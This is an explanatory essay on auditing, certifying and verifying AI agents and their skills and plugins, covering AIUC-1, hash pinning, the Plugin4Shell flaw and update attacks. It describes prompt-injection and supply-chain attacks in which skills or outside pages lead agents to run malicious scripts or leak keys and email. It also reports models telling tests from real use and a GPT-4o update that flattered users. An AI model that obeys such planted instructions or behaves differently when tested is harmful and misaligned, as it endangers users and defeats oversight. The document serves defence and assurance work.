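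More scanners do not help when the danger comes from a combination of skills. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a backup skill that copies login keys to a shared folder and a debugging skill, by another author, that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. Each has a legitimate purpose, but a malicious web page could get an agent to run one after the other, publishing the keys. Among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, the researchers found two risky combinations and showed that both attacks worked. A marketplace can't rule out such combinations before listing a skill, because it doesn't know what else each user has installed. That check has to happen on the user's machine, where limits on what the agent may read and send can also contain the damage.

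## Testing and auditing models and whole agents

A skill is a fixed set of files, so anyone with a copy can examine exactly what the scanner examined. An agent is harder to examine fully because its behaviour also depends on the model, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools it can call, the documents it reads and what the user types. A support agent that can only look up orders may be harmless, but the same agent with a refund tool could give away money. If customers can switch ten tools on or off, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, even with the same prompt and model.

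The same input can also produce different results, because most models generate text partly at random. If an attack works on 10% of attempts, a tester who tries it once will miss it nine times out of ten. An issuer can therefore attest only to how an agent behaved in a sample of situations, and the value of the attestation depends on how the tester chose that sample.

### What a clean test result can prove

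If an agent completes *n* independent trials that resemble ordinary use without failing, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. An agent that fails with probability *p* on each use has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing every trial. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large because ln 0.05 is about −3.

In 2026, the accounting firm KPMG obtained a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work. CFO Dive reports that more than 900 technical tests of the agent revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. If these had been 900 independent samples of ordinary use, they would put the rate of serious failures below 3/900, or one in 300. An agent that conducted 30,000 interviews a year could have almost 100 serious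 failures and still be within that limit. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, KPMG would need about 300,000 tests without a serious failure.

These tests cannot establish even the bound of one in 300, because the formula applies only to a random sample of the use in question. Many of the tests were deliberate attempts to make the agent fail, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. A clean result on such hard tests is still encouraging. The tests also covered several kinds of failure, and if they were divided evenly among six kinds, the bound for each would be 3/150, or 2%.

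Tests are also not independent if they repeat the same idea. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, cautions that a library of 5,000 attack scenarios may contain many versions of each attack. If 900 tests were 30 attacks, each worded 30 ways, the bound could be nearer to 10% than to 0.3%.

The bound offers no protection when an adversary chooses the inputs. It limits the average failure rate, but an attacker needs only one input that works. Suppose an agent obeys a malicious request in one out of every million wordings. A tester who tries 900 random wordings has less than a 0.1% chance of finding one that works, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it and succeed every time. Attackers can also keep trying, as they can with scanners.

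Testers therefore have to search for failures as an attacker would, and their reports should describe the search. "Five specialists who could read the system prompt spent two weeks trying to extract customer records and failed" is more useful than a count of prompts, and another team could repeat the attempt. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

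### How a vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate

KPMG's certificate was issued under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched in 2025. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, lists 51 requirements for AIUC-1, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. They fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Under reliability, for example, testers look for invented answers and for tool calls the agent had no authority to make. Society covers safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks.

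Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. The vendor decides which agents to put forward, usually starting with those that have the most autonomy or the most sensitive data.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
3. AIUC works with the vendor to close them.
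4. AIUC attacks the agent with simulated threats, including prompt injection and attempts to extract data.
5. The audit firm reviews the evidence and judges whether the agent meets the standard.

Another auditor, Sensiba, says the review must include the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC then issues the certificate. Fin, which sells a certified customer-service agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months. Mindgard found no published procedure for agents that fail one of these later tests.

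The amount of testing seems to vary. AINews reported that certification requires more than 5,000 simulated attacks, several times KPMG's figure. The two sources may count tests differently, but a buyer can't assume that every certified agent has had the same testing.

Supporters' best argument is that AIUC-1 involves attacks on the agent itself, while many compliance schemes only check documents. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, and a revision in January 2026 added controls for voice agents. KPMG lists Fin, the legal AI company Harvey and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable as fellow certificate holders. Most of the praise comes from auditors and certificate holders, who benefit if buyers respect the certificate. KPMG has also joined the group of security leaders that helps shape the standard. But Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at KPMG's US firm, told CFO Dive that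 the certificate is evidence of rigour and does not remove the risk.

### AIUC's other business

AIUC also arranges insurance for agents. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to obtain the AIUC-1 certificate and the first to buy a policy that depends on it. AIUC's chief executive, Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test Toyota's cars, and that AI needs something similar. Insurers fund the best-known of these bodies in the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It usually buys its test cars from dealers, so the carmaker can't supply a specially prepared one, whereas an AIUC-1 applicant chooses both the agent and the auditor.

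*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an analysis by the security executive Zeltser, raises three concerns. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so vendors have wide discretion over what to certify, including which tools and data flows to count. Vendors also choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business. Zeltser is most concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security researcher Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step.

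AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost them money. But by Mindgard's account, AIUC designs and prices the policies, and a licensed insurer pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, and may earn more when claims are low. After a large claim, AIUC could therefore lose a bonus and perhaps its relationship with the insurer, but not the amount of the claim. The founders' argument would be more convincing if AIUC published how much of its income depends on claims.

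AIUC also helps vendors prepare for the tests it then runs, so it is partly examining the results of its own advice. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice, which keeps the document review separate. But AIUC still runs the attacks on the agent, which are the most informative part of the process.

A certificate can still be useful to a buyer who reads the report behind it. Zeltser recommends checking which agent, model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly results. He also advises buyers to look closely at the tests for safety and society, where documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements.

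### The partnership with the AICPA

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body that governs SOC 2 reports, announced a joint certification with AIUC. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners present it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the scheme is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

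Combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 makes sense because each leaves out something a buyer needs. A SOC 2 auditor may find that a company controls its passwords well without ever trying to trick its agent, while an AIUC-1 tester may find that the agent resists attacks but learn less about the company's general security.

The AICPA could also provide some of the outside oversight that Zeltser found missing, because accountants who sign SOC 2 reports need a licence and must follow the profession's independence rules. Those rules did not prevent the suspicious reports that Delve's customers received, and the joint certificate will have the same weakness if companies again choose and pay the auditor.

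### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

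An ISO 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, not its products. An auditor might confirm that the company assesses every new agent before release, records the decision and investigates complaints. The company could do all of this and still release an agent that leaks customer data if its assessors miss the flaw. A vendor that advertises an "ISO 42001-certified agent" is therefore claiming something the auditor did not examine.

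| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A particular agent | A company's management of AI | A company's security controls |
| Simulated attacks on the agent | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Who authorises the auditor | AIUC | A recognised accreditation body | The authority that licenses accountants |
| Renewal | Yearly audit, tests at least quarterly | Every three years, with yearly checks | Usually yearly |

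Schellman recommends using the two AI standards together, though it earns money from auditing against both. Zeltser reaches a similar conclusion. A good management system makes it more likely that someone will notice and fix a flaw after the tests, including one that a model update introduces. But the certified company also defines the scope of its ISO certificate, so a buyer has to check that the scope includes the team that makes the agent.

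### How developers have gamed tests and audits

A developer can make a weak product look strong by testing many versions in private and publishing only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study and said private testing helps developers improve their models.

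Luck alone can produce a good score this way. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring variant will then score about 20 points above its true level, on average. In practice, some variants will be better than others, so part of the gain may be real. Scoring the chosen variant again using only new votes would remove the part due to luck, and publishing all 27 scores would let readers allow for it.

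Meta also submitted a model that differed from the one it released. In April 2025 it announced that Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on the leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta disclosed in the small print. When the leaderboard's operators added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. They said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. A score tied to the hash of the tested weights would have exposed the substitution.

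Companies can also limit an audit's scope and then advertise the result broadly. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced in January 2021 that an outside audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Engler (2021), a Brookings Institution researcher who read the report, wrote that the auditors had examined only one use, a ready-made test for early-career candidates, and not the analysis of applicants' faces, for which critics had attacked the company. The auditors may have done their work well, but HireVue then misleadingly presented a finding about one test as a finding about its assessments in general.

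A vendor could do the same under AIUC-1 by certifying an agent with three tools and selling customers one with thirty under the same product name. The simplest defence is to put the certified scope on the badge, including the agent's version, model and tools.

### Proposals to audit frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, already invite some outside testing. Government institutes and non-profits examine certain models before release, but the developer usually decides how much time and access the testers get. AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software, as the Journal of Accountancy noted in making the case for accountants as AI assessors.

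Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can only send prompts will miss problems. Access to a model's weights lets testers search for attacks more efficiently and examine its internal workings. They can also learn how the developer trained the model and what its own tests found if they have access to its documents and data. Developers object that more access raises the risk of leaks. Auditors could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises without taking copies away.

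*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes audits of a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. Testing models only before public release would miss some of the most capable ones, which never reach the public. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors work for a limited period and rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they would monitor the company continuously and gather enough evidence to detect deliberate deception. A buyer who sees the word "audited" needs to know which level it refers to.

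### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must show that a "high-risk" system meets the law's requirements before selling it, a procedure called conformity assessment. For most systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit, the developer assesses its own product and signs a declaration, with no third party involved. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess some biometric systems, particularly where the developer has not followed official technical standards. AI in products that already need outside approval goes through the existing procedure for those products.

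These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards were late, so EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For now, a vendor that claims its hiring agent is "AI Act certified" is probably referring to a private certificate or its own assessment. Mindgard warns that an AIUC-1 certificate does not by itself demonstrate compliance with the Act.

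General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different rules and need no conformity certificate. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

### Verifiers and government evaluators in US law

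Several American proposals would give private verifiers an official role. In the usual version, the government chooses the safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the case for them. Legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

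Connecticut has gone furthest with this model. A law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers in a pilot. Their certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't give it full immunity. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed. Virginia has ordered a study.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so they could shop for a lenient one. Protection in court adds to the danger because it makes a certificate more valuable to the developer and makes it harder for people harmed by a wrongly certified product to win compensation.

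As an alternative, the essay proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk stands to lose money over it. This goes further than AIUC's arrangement, in which it earns a commission on policies that another company underwrites. Compulsory insurance would work best for losses that an insurer can afford. An insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so it would have little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that exceeds the limit from an even larger one.

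New York City's experience shows that a legal duty to hire an auditor can have little effect. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken it.

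As introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have required the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Its sponsor has since revised it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

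Evaluators employed by the government would not depend on a developer for fees or an invitation. They could also see models that a company uses only internally. But they would need the skill to judge the evidence, and developers can pay people with that skill far more. Staff who hoped to work for a developer later might also hesitate to fail its model.

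## Tying a verdict to the code that runs

Reviewers, scanners and testers examine one copy of a tool at one moment. An agent later loads a copy that it may have fetched from somewhere else, and that copy can pull in pages or packages that no reviewer saw. Even a correct verdict is worth little if it describes different code from the code that runs. An issuer can tie the two together loosely or tightly:

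| The verdict identifies the tool by | What a user can confirm | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Its name | The tool came from the listed address | Every file, and who controls the address |
| Its name and version number | The publisher gave this copy that number | The files, if the host lets publishers reuse a number |
| A hash of the whole package | Each file is the one the issuer examined | Anything the tool fetches when it runs |
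| A hash of the package and of everything it fetches | The fetched files are also the ones the issuer examined | Live data, packages the agent picks for itself, and code on remote servers |

### Names that change hands

When a verdict is attached only to a name, users assume it also covers whatever appears under that name later. Red Hat warns that someone who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch, its main line of code, at that moment. A marketplace can prevent this by pinning the plugin to one exact version, identified by a hash.

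The owner of a name can change as well. Many marketplaces link to skills in GitHub repositories instead of storing them. If a developer renames their GitHub account, someone else can sometimes claim the old name and put a new repository at the old address. The marketplace's listing then sends users to the new owner's files.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, looked for this weakness among skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. They registered the abandoned account names and kept them so that nobody else could take them. They then checked whether GitHub would let them recreate the repositories, but did not recreate any. Seven repositories were open to takeover, and 121 skills pointed to them, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. On skills.sh the median affected skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. The numbers are small partly because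 GitHub retires the names of heavily downloaded repositories. They are also a minimum, since the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars (user bookmarks).

*Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by the security firm AIR, gives a much higher count from the firm's earlier research: 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR describes those skills as hijacked, whereas Holzbauer and colleagues showed only that a takeover was possible. AIR also sells protection against these attacks, including a marketplace of vetted add-ons, and SiliconANGLE reports that more than 20 companies use its platform. Its figures for affected agents therefore need outside confirmation, though this is no reason to dismiss its findings.

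ClawHub is less exposed to takeovers because it distributes its own copy of each skill. Holzbauer and colleagues urged the other two marketplaces to do the same. Stored copies would also let people recheck old verdicts. When the researchers tried to collect the skills in the marketplaces' indexes, 21,800 were no longer in the listed repositories. A marketplace that prefers to link could at least record the number GitHub gives each account, which stays the same when the account's name changes, and suspend a listing if the number no longer matches.

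### Version numbers

How reliably a version number identifies code depends on who can move it to different code. npm never lets a publisher reuse the number of a released version, so the number identifies one set of files as long as npm enforces that rule. On GitHub, a project's maintainers can usually move a version label to different code.

In March 2025, attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub's build service that more than 23,000 repositories used. They moved its version labels to code that printed a project's passwords and keys in build logs. Projects that selected the add-on by version number ran this code, while those that had pinned it to a commit hash generally kept the harmless code.

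### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

Pinning to a hash should remove this problem. A marketplace reviews one commit of a plugin and puts the commit's hash in its catalogue, and the agent installs only that commit. The agent still has to check that it received the commit it requested.

In September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned commit but never confirmed that the code they received matched it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could send the agent different code, and the agent would still report a normal installation at the pinned commit. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. The attacker could be a dishonest author, someone with a maintainer's stolen password, or the new owner of an abandoned repository. Because agents can update plugins automatically, the attack might work without the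 user clicking anything.

Users would have been exposed even if the marketplace reviewed the plugin well and published the right hash. AIR points out that no marketplace can fully repair the flaw, because the comparison has to happen inside the agent. According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adding one line to the agent is enough. After fetching the code, the agent works out which commit it has and stops if that differs from the pin.

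AIR told the four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on September 27:

| Agent | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported or found |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the program |

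Google had moved consumer users of Gemini CLI to a successor in June, but anyone still running the old program is still vulnerable. GitHub's documentation described pinned Copilot plugins as immune to later changes in a repository's branches, but the flaw defeated that protection.

Even the fixes were easy to miss. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes but don't mention the check. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four companies and no CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track known flaws. A company that postpones updates until it sees a security reason would not have known to install this one.

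OpenClaw had a related flaw earlier, when it failed to enforce hashes on ClawHub plugins. Five popular agents therefore shipped without a working comparison, so an issuer shouldn't assume that users' software makes one. A marketplace could test this by listing a harmless plugin that tries to deliver code other than the pinned version, then recording which agents refuse it.

The type of hash matters too. Git, the system behind GitHub, traditionally identifies commits with SHA-1, an older function than SHA-256. In 2017, researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git now detects the known method of doing this, and an attacker would have to prepare both versions before the review, so the risk is much smaller than the risk from an agent that never compares hashes. An issuer can avoid this risk by also publishing a SHA-256 hash of the package.

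### AIR's landing-page skill

A hash of the package covers only what is inside it. AIR exploited this limit in an experiment that it published on June 22, 2026. The firm wrote a skill called brand-landingpage for building a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill instructed the agent to set up Stitch by following the documentation at an address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR.

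The link in the skill at first led to Google's real documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones skills.sh uses. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. No file in the skill had changed, so its hash still matched.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR counted them with the script, which only sent the user's email address to AIR, so only AIR has the evidence for that number. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* also attributes the figure to the firm. AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents, which goes well beyond collecting an email address. An attacker might have been able to take control the same way, but the experiment did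 not show that this would have worked on all 26,000.

Other parts of the story have independent support. Hoppe (2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*) tracked down the proposal to add the skill to a popular GitHub collection, the maintainers' review and the skill file, which was still online on September 23. The collection had around 36,000 stars, which made the new skill look well established. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security firm Trail of Bits got skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh. The Hacker News also reports that real attackers had for months been submitting clean skills and keeping their malware on outside sites.

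Hoppe argues that the usual scanners could not have caught the skill, because every instruction in it was ordinary good practice for a new tool and only the address was wrong. That is true of a scanner that looks for malicious text. A reviewer could have checked who owned the address and found that Google didn't. A marketplace could also refuse to call a skill "benign" while it sends the agent to outside instructions. Anthropic's directory bans such skills. On an open marketplace, such a rule would affect many add-ons. SiliconANGLE reports that, by AIR's count, more than 17,800 public add-ons with 6.7 million installations take instructions from unverified outside sources.

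An outside link can also turn bad without the skill's author intending it. Programmers often write a made-up web address as a placeholder in an example, and somebody else can register it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the security firm Manifold found such addresses in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. The sites were cloaked, showing the scam only to some visitors, so a scanner that revisited the links might have seen a harmless page.

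### Hashing everything the package fetches

To cover the files that a tool downloads, the issuer can list their hashes too, much as developers do when they sign a model's files. If a skill and its downloads consist of files *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the issuer signs Hash(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂ ‖ … ‖ *h*ₙ), where *h*ᵢ = Hash(*f*ᵢ) and ‖ means "followed by". The agent accepts a download only if its hash is on the list. Developers already use such lists, called lockfiles, for the libraries their programs depend on. If AIR's skill had included a lockfile covering the documentation page, the agent would have rejected the replacement.

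The list has to include the libraries that other libraries fetch, so it can grow long, and each new entry makes the verdict go out of date sooner. Suppose a skill relies on 20 outside files, and each has a 1% chance of changing in any week, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are unchanged after four weeks is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. Once a file changes, the user has to run the old version, which may lack security fixes, or wait for a new verdict. Authors can shorten the list by copying documentation into the skill instead of linking to it.

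Some content can't go on a list. A skill that summarises the news has to read pages that did not exist when the issuer examined the skill. Coding agents also choose software for themselves. Tencent (2026) describes an agent that, when asked for a website, decides which outside libraries and versions it needs and installs them. Neither the skill's author nor the issuer could have listed those libraries in advance.

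For such tools, the verdict can cover limits on the agent instead of particular files. An employer could let its agents install libraries only from an internal store of approved versions, and require them to treat web pages as information, never as instructions. A network filter can easily enforce the first limit by blocking other sources. The second is much harder to enforce because language models don't reliably keep information and instructions apart.

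### Hosted tools and models

A user of a hosted tool never receives its code, so the user's software can hash only what the server sends. Molecule AI, a platform for agents, plans to have authors sign each tool's definition (its name, description and the inputs it accepts). The platform would store a hash of the inputs' format and refuse to connect if the format had changed since the last verified session.

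Signed definitions would make it harder to slip misleading text into a tool's description, which the agent reads and may follow. But the operator could still change the program behind the tool without changing the definition. An email tool could start sending its operator a copy of every message, and the definition's signature and hash would still pass verification.

Hosted models have the same problem. A provider can replace a model, or compress it to save money, and keep the name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta released. Eleven gave measurably different answers. A safety test of the original weights would no longer describe exactly what customers of those 11 were using, though the differences don't prove that they were worse, and a compressed model may be good enough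 for many uses. The method needs a trusted copy for comparison, so with a closed model, outsiders can only compare today's answers with ones they saved earlier.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can provide stronger evidence about a remote server. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of what software it has loaded. The details vary by manufacturer, but the process usually works like this:

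1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. The server loads the tool into a protected area of memory. As it loads each component *c*, the chip updates a running value *m* to Hash(*m* ‖ Hash(*c*)). The final value depends on every component and on their order.
3. The user's software sends the server a new random number.
4. The chip signs *m* together with that number, so that the server can't reuse an old statement.
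5. The user's software checks the signature and compares *m* with the value in the issuer's verdict. It sends private data only if they match.

The signed statement usually also includes a key for encrypting the connection. Without it, a dishonest operator could pass the questions to an approved server and the private data to another.

In 2024, Apple announced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the hash of each server software release in a public log, and the phone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running a listed release. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can sign similar statements, so a provider could extend the method to large models.

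The signature proves what the server loaded, but not that the software is harmless. To connect *m* with code that someone has reviewed, outsiders need the source code and a build process that always gives the same result. If the software later fetches a script or a new set of weights, the original value of *m* doesn't cover the addition, and outsiders won't detect it unless the software measures that too. AIR's skill would have got past hardware attestation for the same reason it got past a hash.

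Users must also trust that the signing key has stayed inside the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix reported that they had extracted such keys from fully updated servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with an extracted key can sign a false statement about what a server is running. The researchers needed physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their protections.

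Hardware attestation is weaker evidence about a company that has physical control of the server. If a small company runs its tool on servers rented from a large cloud provider, its staff probably can't open them, so attestation gives users good evidence about that company. If the company keeps the servers in its own building, users are relying on the honesty of the party they wanted to check. A verdict based on hardware attestation should therefore state who has physical control of the server.

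### What a verdict should name

- **The package:** a SHA-256 hash of all its files, with the version number for human readers.
- **The source:** the repository, the publisher's permanent account number, and a place where anyone can get the exact copy that the issuer examined.
- **Fixed downloads:** a hash for every library, script and page that the tool fetches and that should not change.
- **Live sources:** each address that the tool reads afresh, who controls it, and whether the tool treats what it finds there as instructions.
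- **Remote services:** the operator, a hash of the tool definitions, and the date of the last test. If the server supports hardware attestation, also the expected value of *m*, the type of chip and who has physical control of the machine.
- **The model:** a hash of the weights, or the provider's most specific dated version name if the weights are private.
- **The setting:** the agent program, its version, and the permissions it had during the examination.
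- **The examination:** the method, the scanner's version, the date, and any files or links that the issuer could not inspect.
- **The final check:** which program compares the hashes, whether it does so at installation or every time the tool runs, and whether it blocks the tool or only warns the user when they differ.

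## Keeping a verdict up to date

A verdict describes a tool as it was on the day someone examined it. It can become wrong if the publisher releases a new version, someone else takes over the tool, researchers discover a new attack or flaw, or the model that drives the tool changes.

| Change | What should trigger a new examination | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| New version | A different hash for the package, or for any page or library it fetches | The difference from the last approved version, and from time to time the whole package |
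| New owner | A new maintainer, signing key, account number or domain registration | The new owner's identity and first releases |
| New attack or flaw | A published flaw in a component, a new detection rule, or an outside report | Every stored copy that contains the component or matches the rule |
| New model | A new model version, or different answers to a fixed set of test prompts | The agent's behaviour with the same tools and permissions |

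### Malicious updates

The group that Koi calls ShadyPanda ran legitimate browser extensions for years before misusing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that Clean Master and four other extensions had worked normally since 2018, until an update in mid-2024 made them download and run new code every hour. The code recorded which websites the extensions' 300,000 users visited. Five other extensions, for Microsoft's Edge browser, had over 4 million users and collected search terms and mouse clicks. A Koi researcher quoted in Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware* said Google had "featured and verified" some of the group's extensions.

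Koi published its findings in December 2025, about 18 months after the Clean Master update. It blamed stores for examining an extension at submission and not monitoring it afterwards. That criticism may be too broad, because many of the group's cruder extensions, which hijacked searches, disappeared from the stores within weeks. But an update that lets an extension run downloaded code deserves a human review, even if the extension has a good record.

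A much smaller change made postmark-mcp malicious. This MCP server let agents send email through the Postmark service, but Postmark had not published it. Koi found that 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, 2025. OSV's public record of the malware, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days later.

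Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation. ThaiCERT puts the total at about 1,643 downloads, so downloads can't have stayed at 1,500 a week for long. One company may also have made many of the downloads.

A reviewer reading version 1.0.16 could easily have missed line 231 among the ordinary email code, but a comparison with the previous version would have shown that line as the only change. An issuer that keeps the last approved copy can therefore re-examine most updates quickly. It still needs to read the whole package occasionally, since an attacker can spread a malicious change over several updates that each look harmless.

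The July 2026 campaign that passed 1.7 million installations also started with clean files. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to an account that copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name on July 2. By July 5, people were installing the copied skills from skills.sh, and the files still matched the originals. On July 11, the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run a program for stealing passwords and cloud keys. The skills ranked eighth on the skills.sh trending list that day. Zenity noticed them on August 1, and the companies behind skills.sh and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report.

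A scan on July 5 could correctly have passed these skills. A later scan could also have passed them if it read only the main skill files, because the malicious command was in the setup guide. An agent opened that guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Other skills in the family also directed the agent to the guide.

The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Outsiders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas spotting the skills took three weeks.

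The 1.7 million figure is a poor measure of the number of victims. It adds up the counters of several skills, and Zenity Labs warns that the counters do not count individual users. The family had six skills on the trending list, and individual counters later stood near 300,000. If most people installed the whole set, the number of separate installations was closer to 300,000. Some of those came before July 11, and installing a skill did not by itself run the malware.

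### New owners and new attacks

A tool can change hands without any change to its files. The developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with more than 2 million users, sold it in June 2020, and Google removed it as malware in February 2021. A marketplace can require publishers to report a sale, and can suspend the verdict until it has checked the buyer. But a dishonest buyer could take over the seller's account and password without reporting the sale, and nobody would see a change until the next release. The marketplace would then depend on its examination of new versions.

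Research can also undermine a verdict when neither the tool nor its owner has changed. If a library turns out to have a flaw, an issuer with a list of each tool's components can find the verdicts it needs to reopen. If a scanner gains a rule for a new attack, the issuer can run the updated scanner on stored copies of the tools. OpenClaw said in February 2026 that it would rescan every active skill daily. But daily scans don't help with text that a scanner can't read, as with the padded skill that stayed on ClawHub after JFrog exposed it. A credible outside report should therefore lead to a human review.

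### Models that change under the same name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84% of the time, but the June version was right only 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. Software that requested the model by its plain name, "gpt-4", moved to the June version automatically.

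In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so agreeable that it encouraged users' doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said its pre-release tests had looked good, but none had specifically measured flattery.

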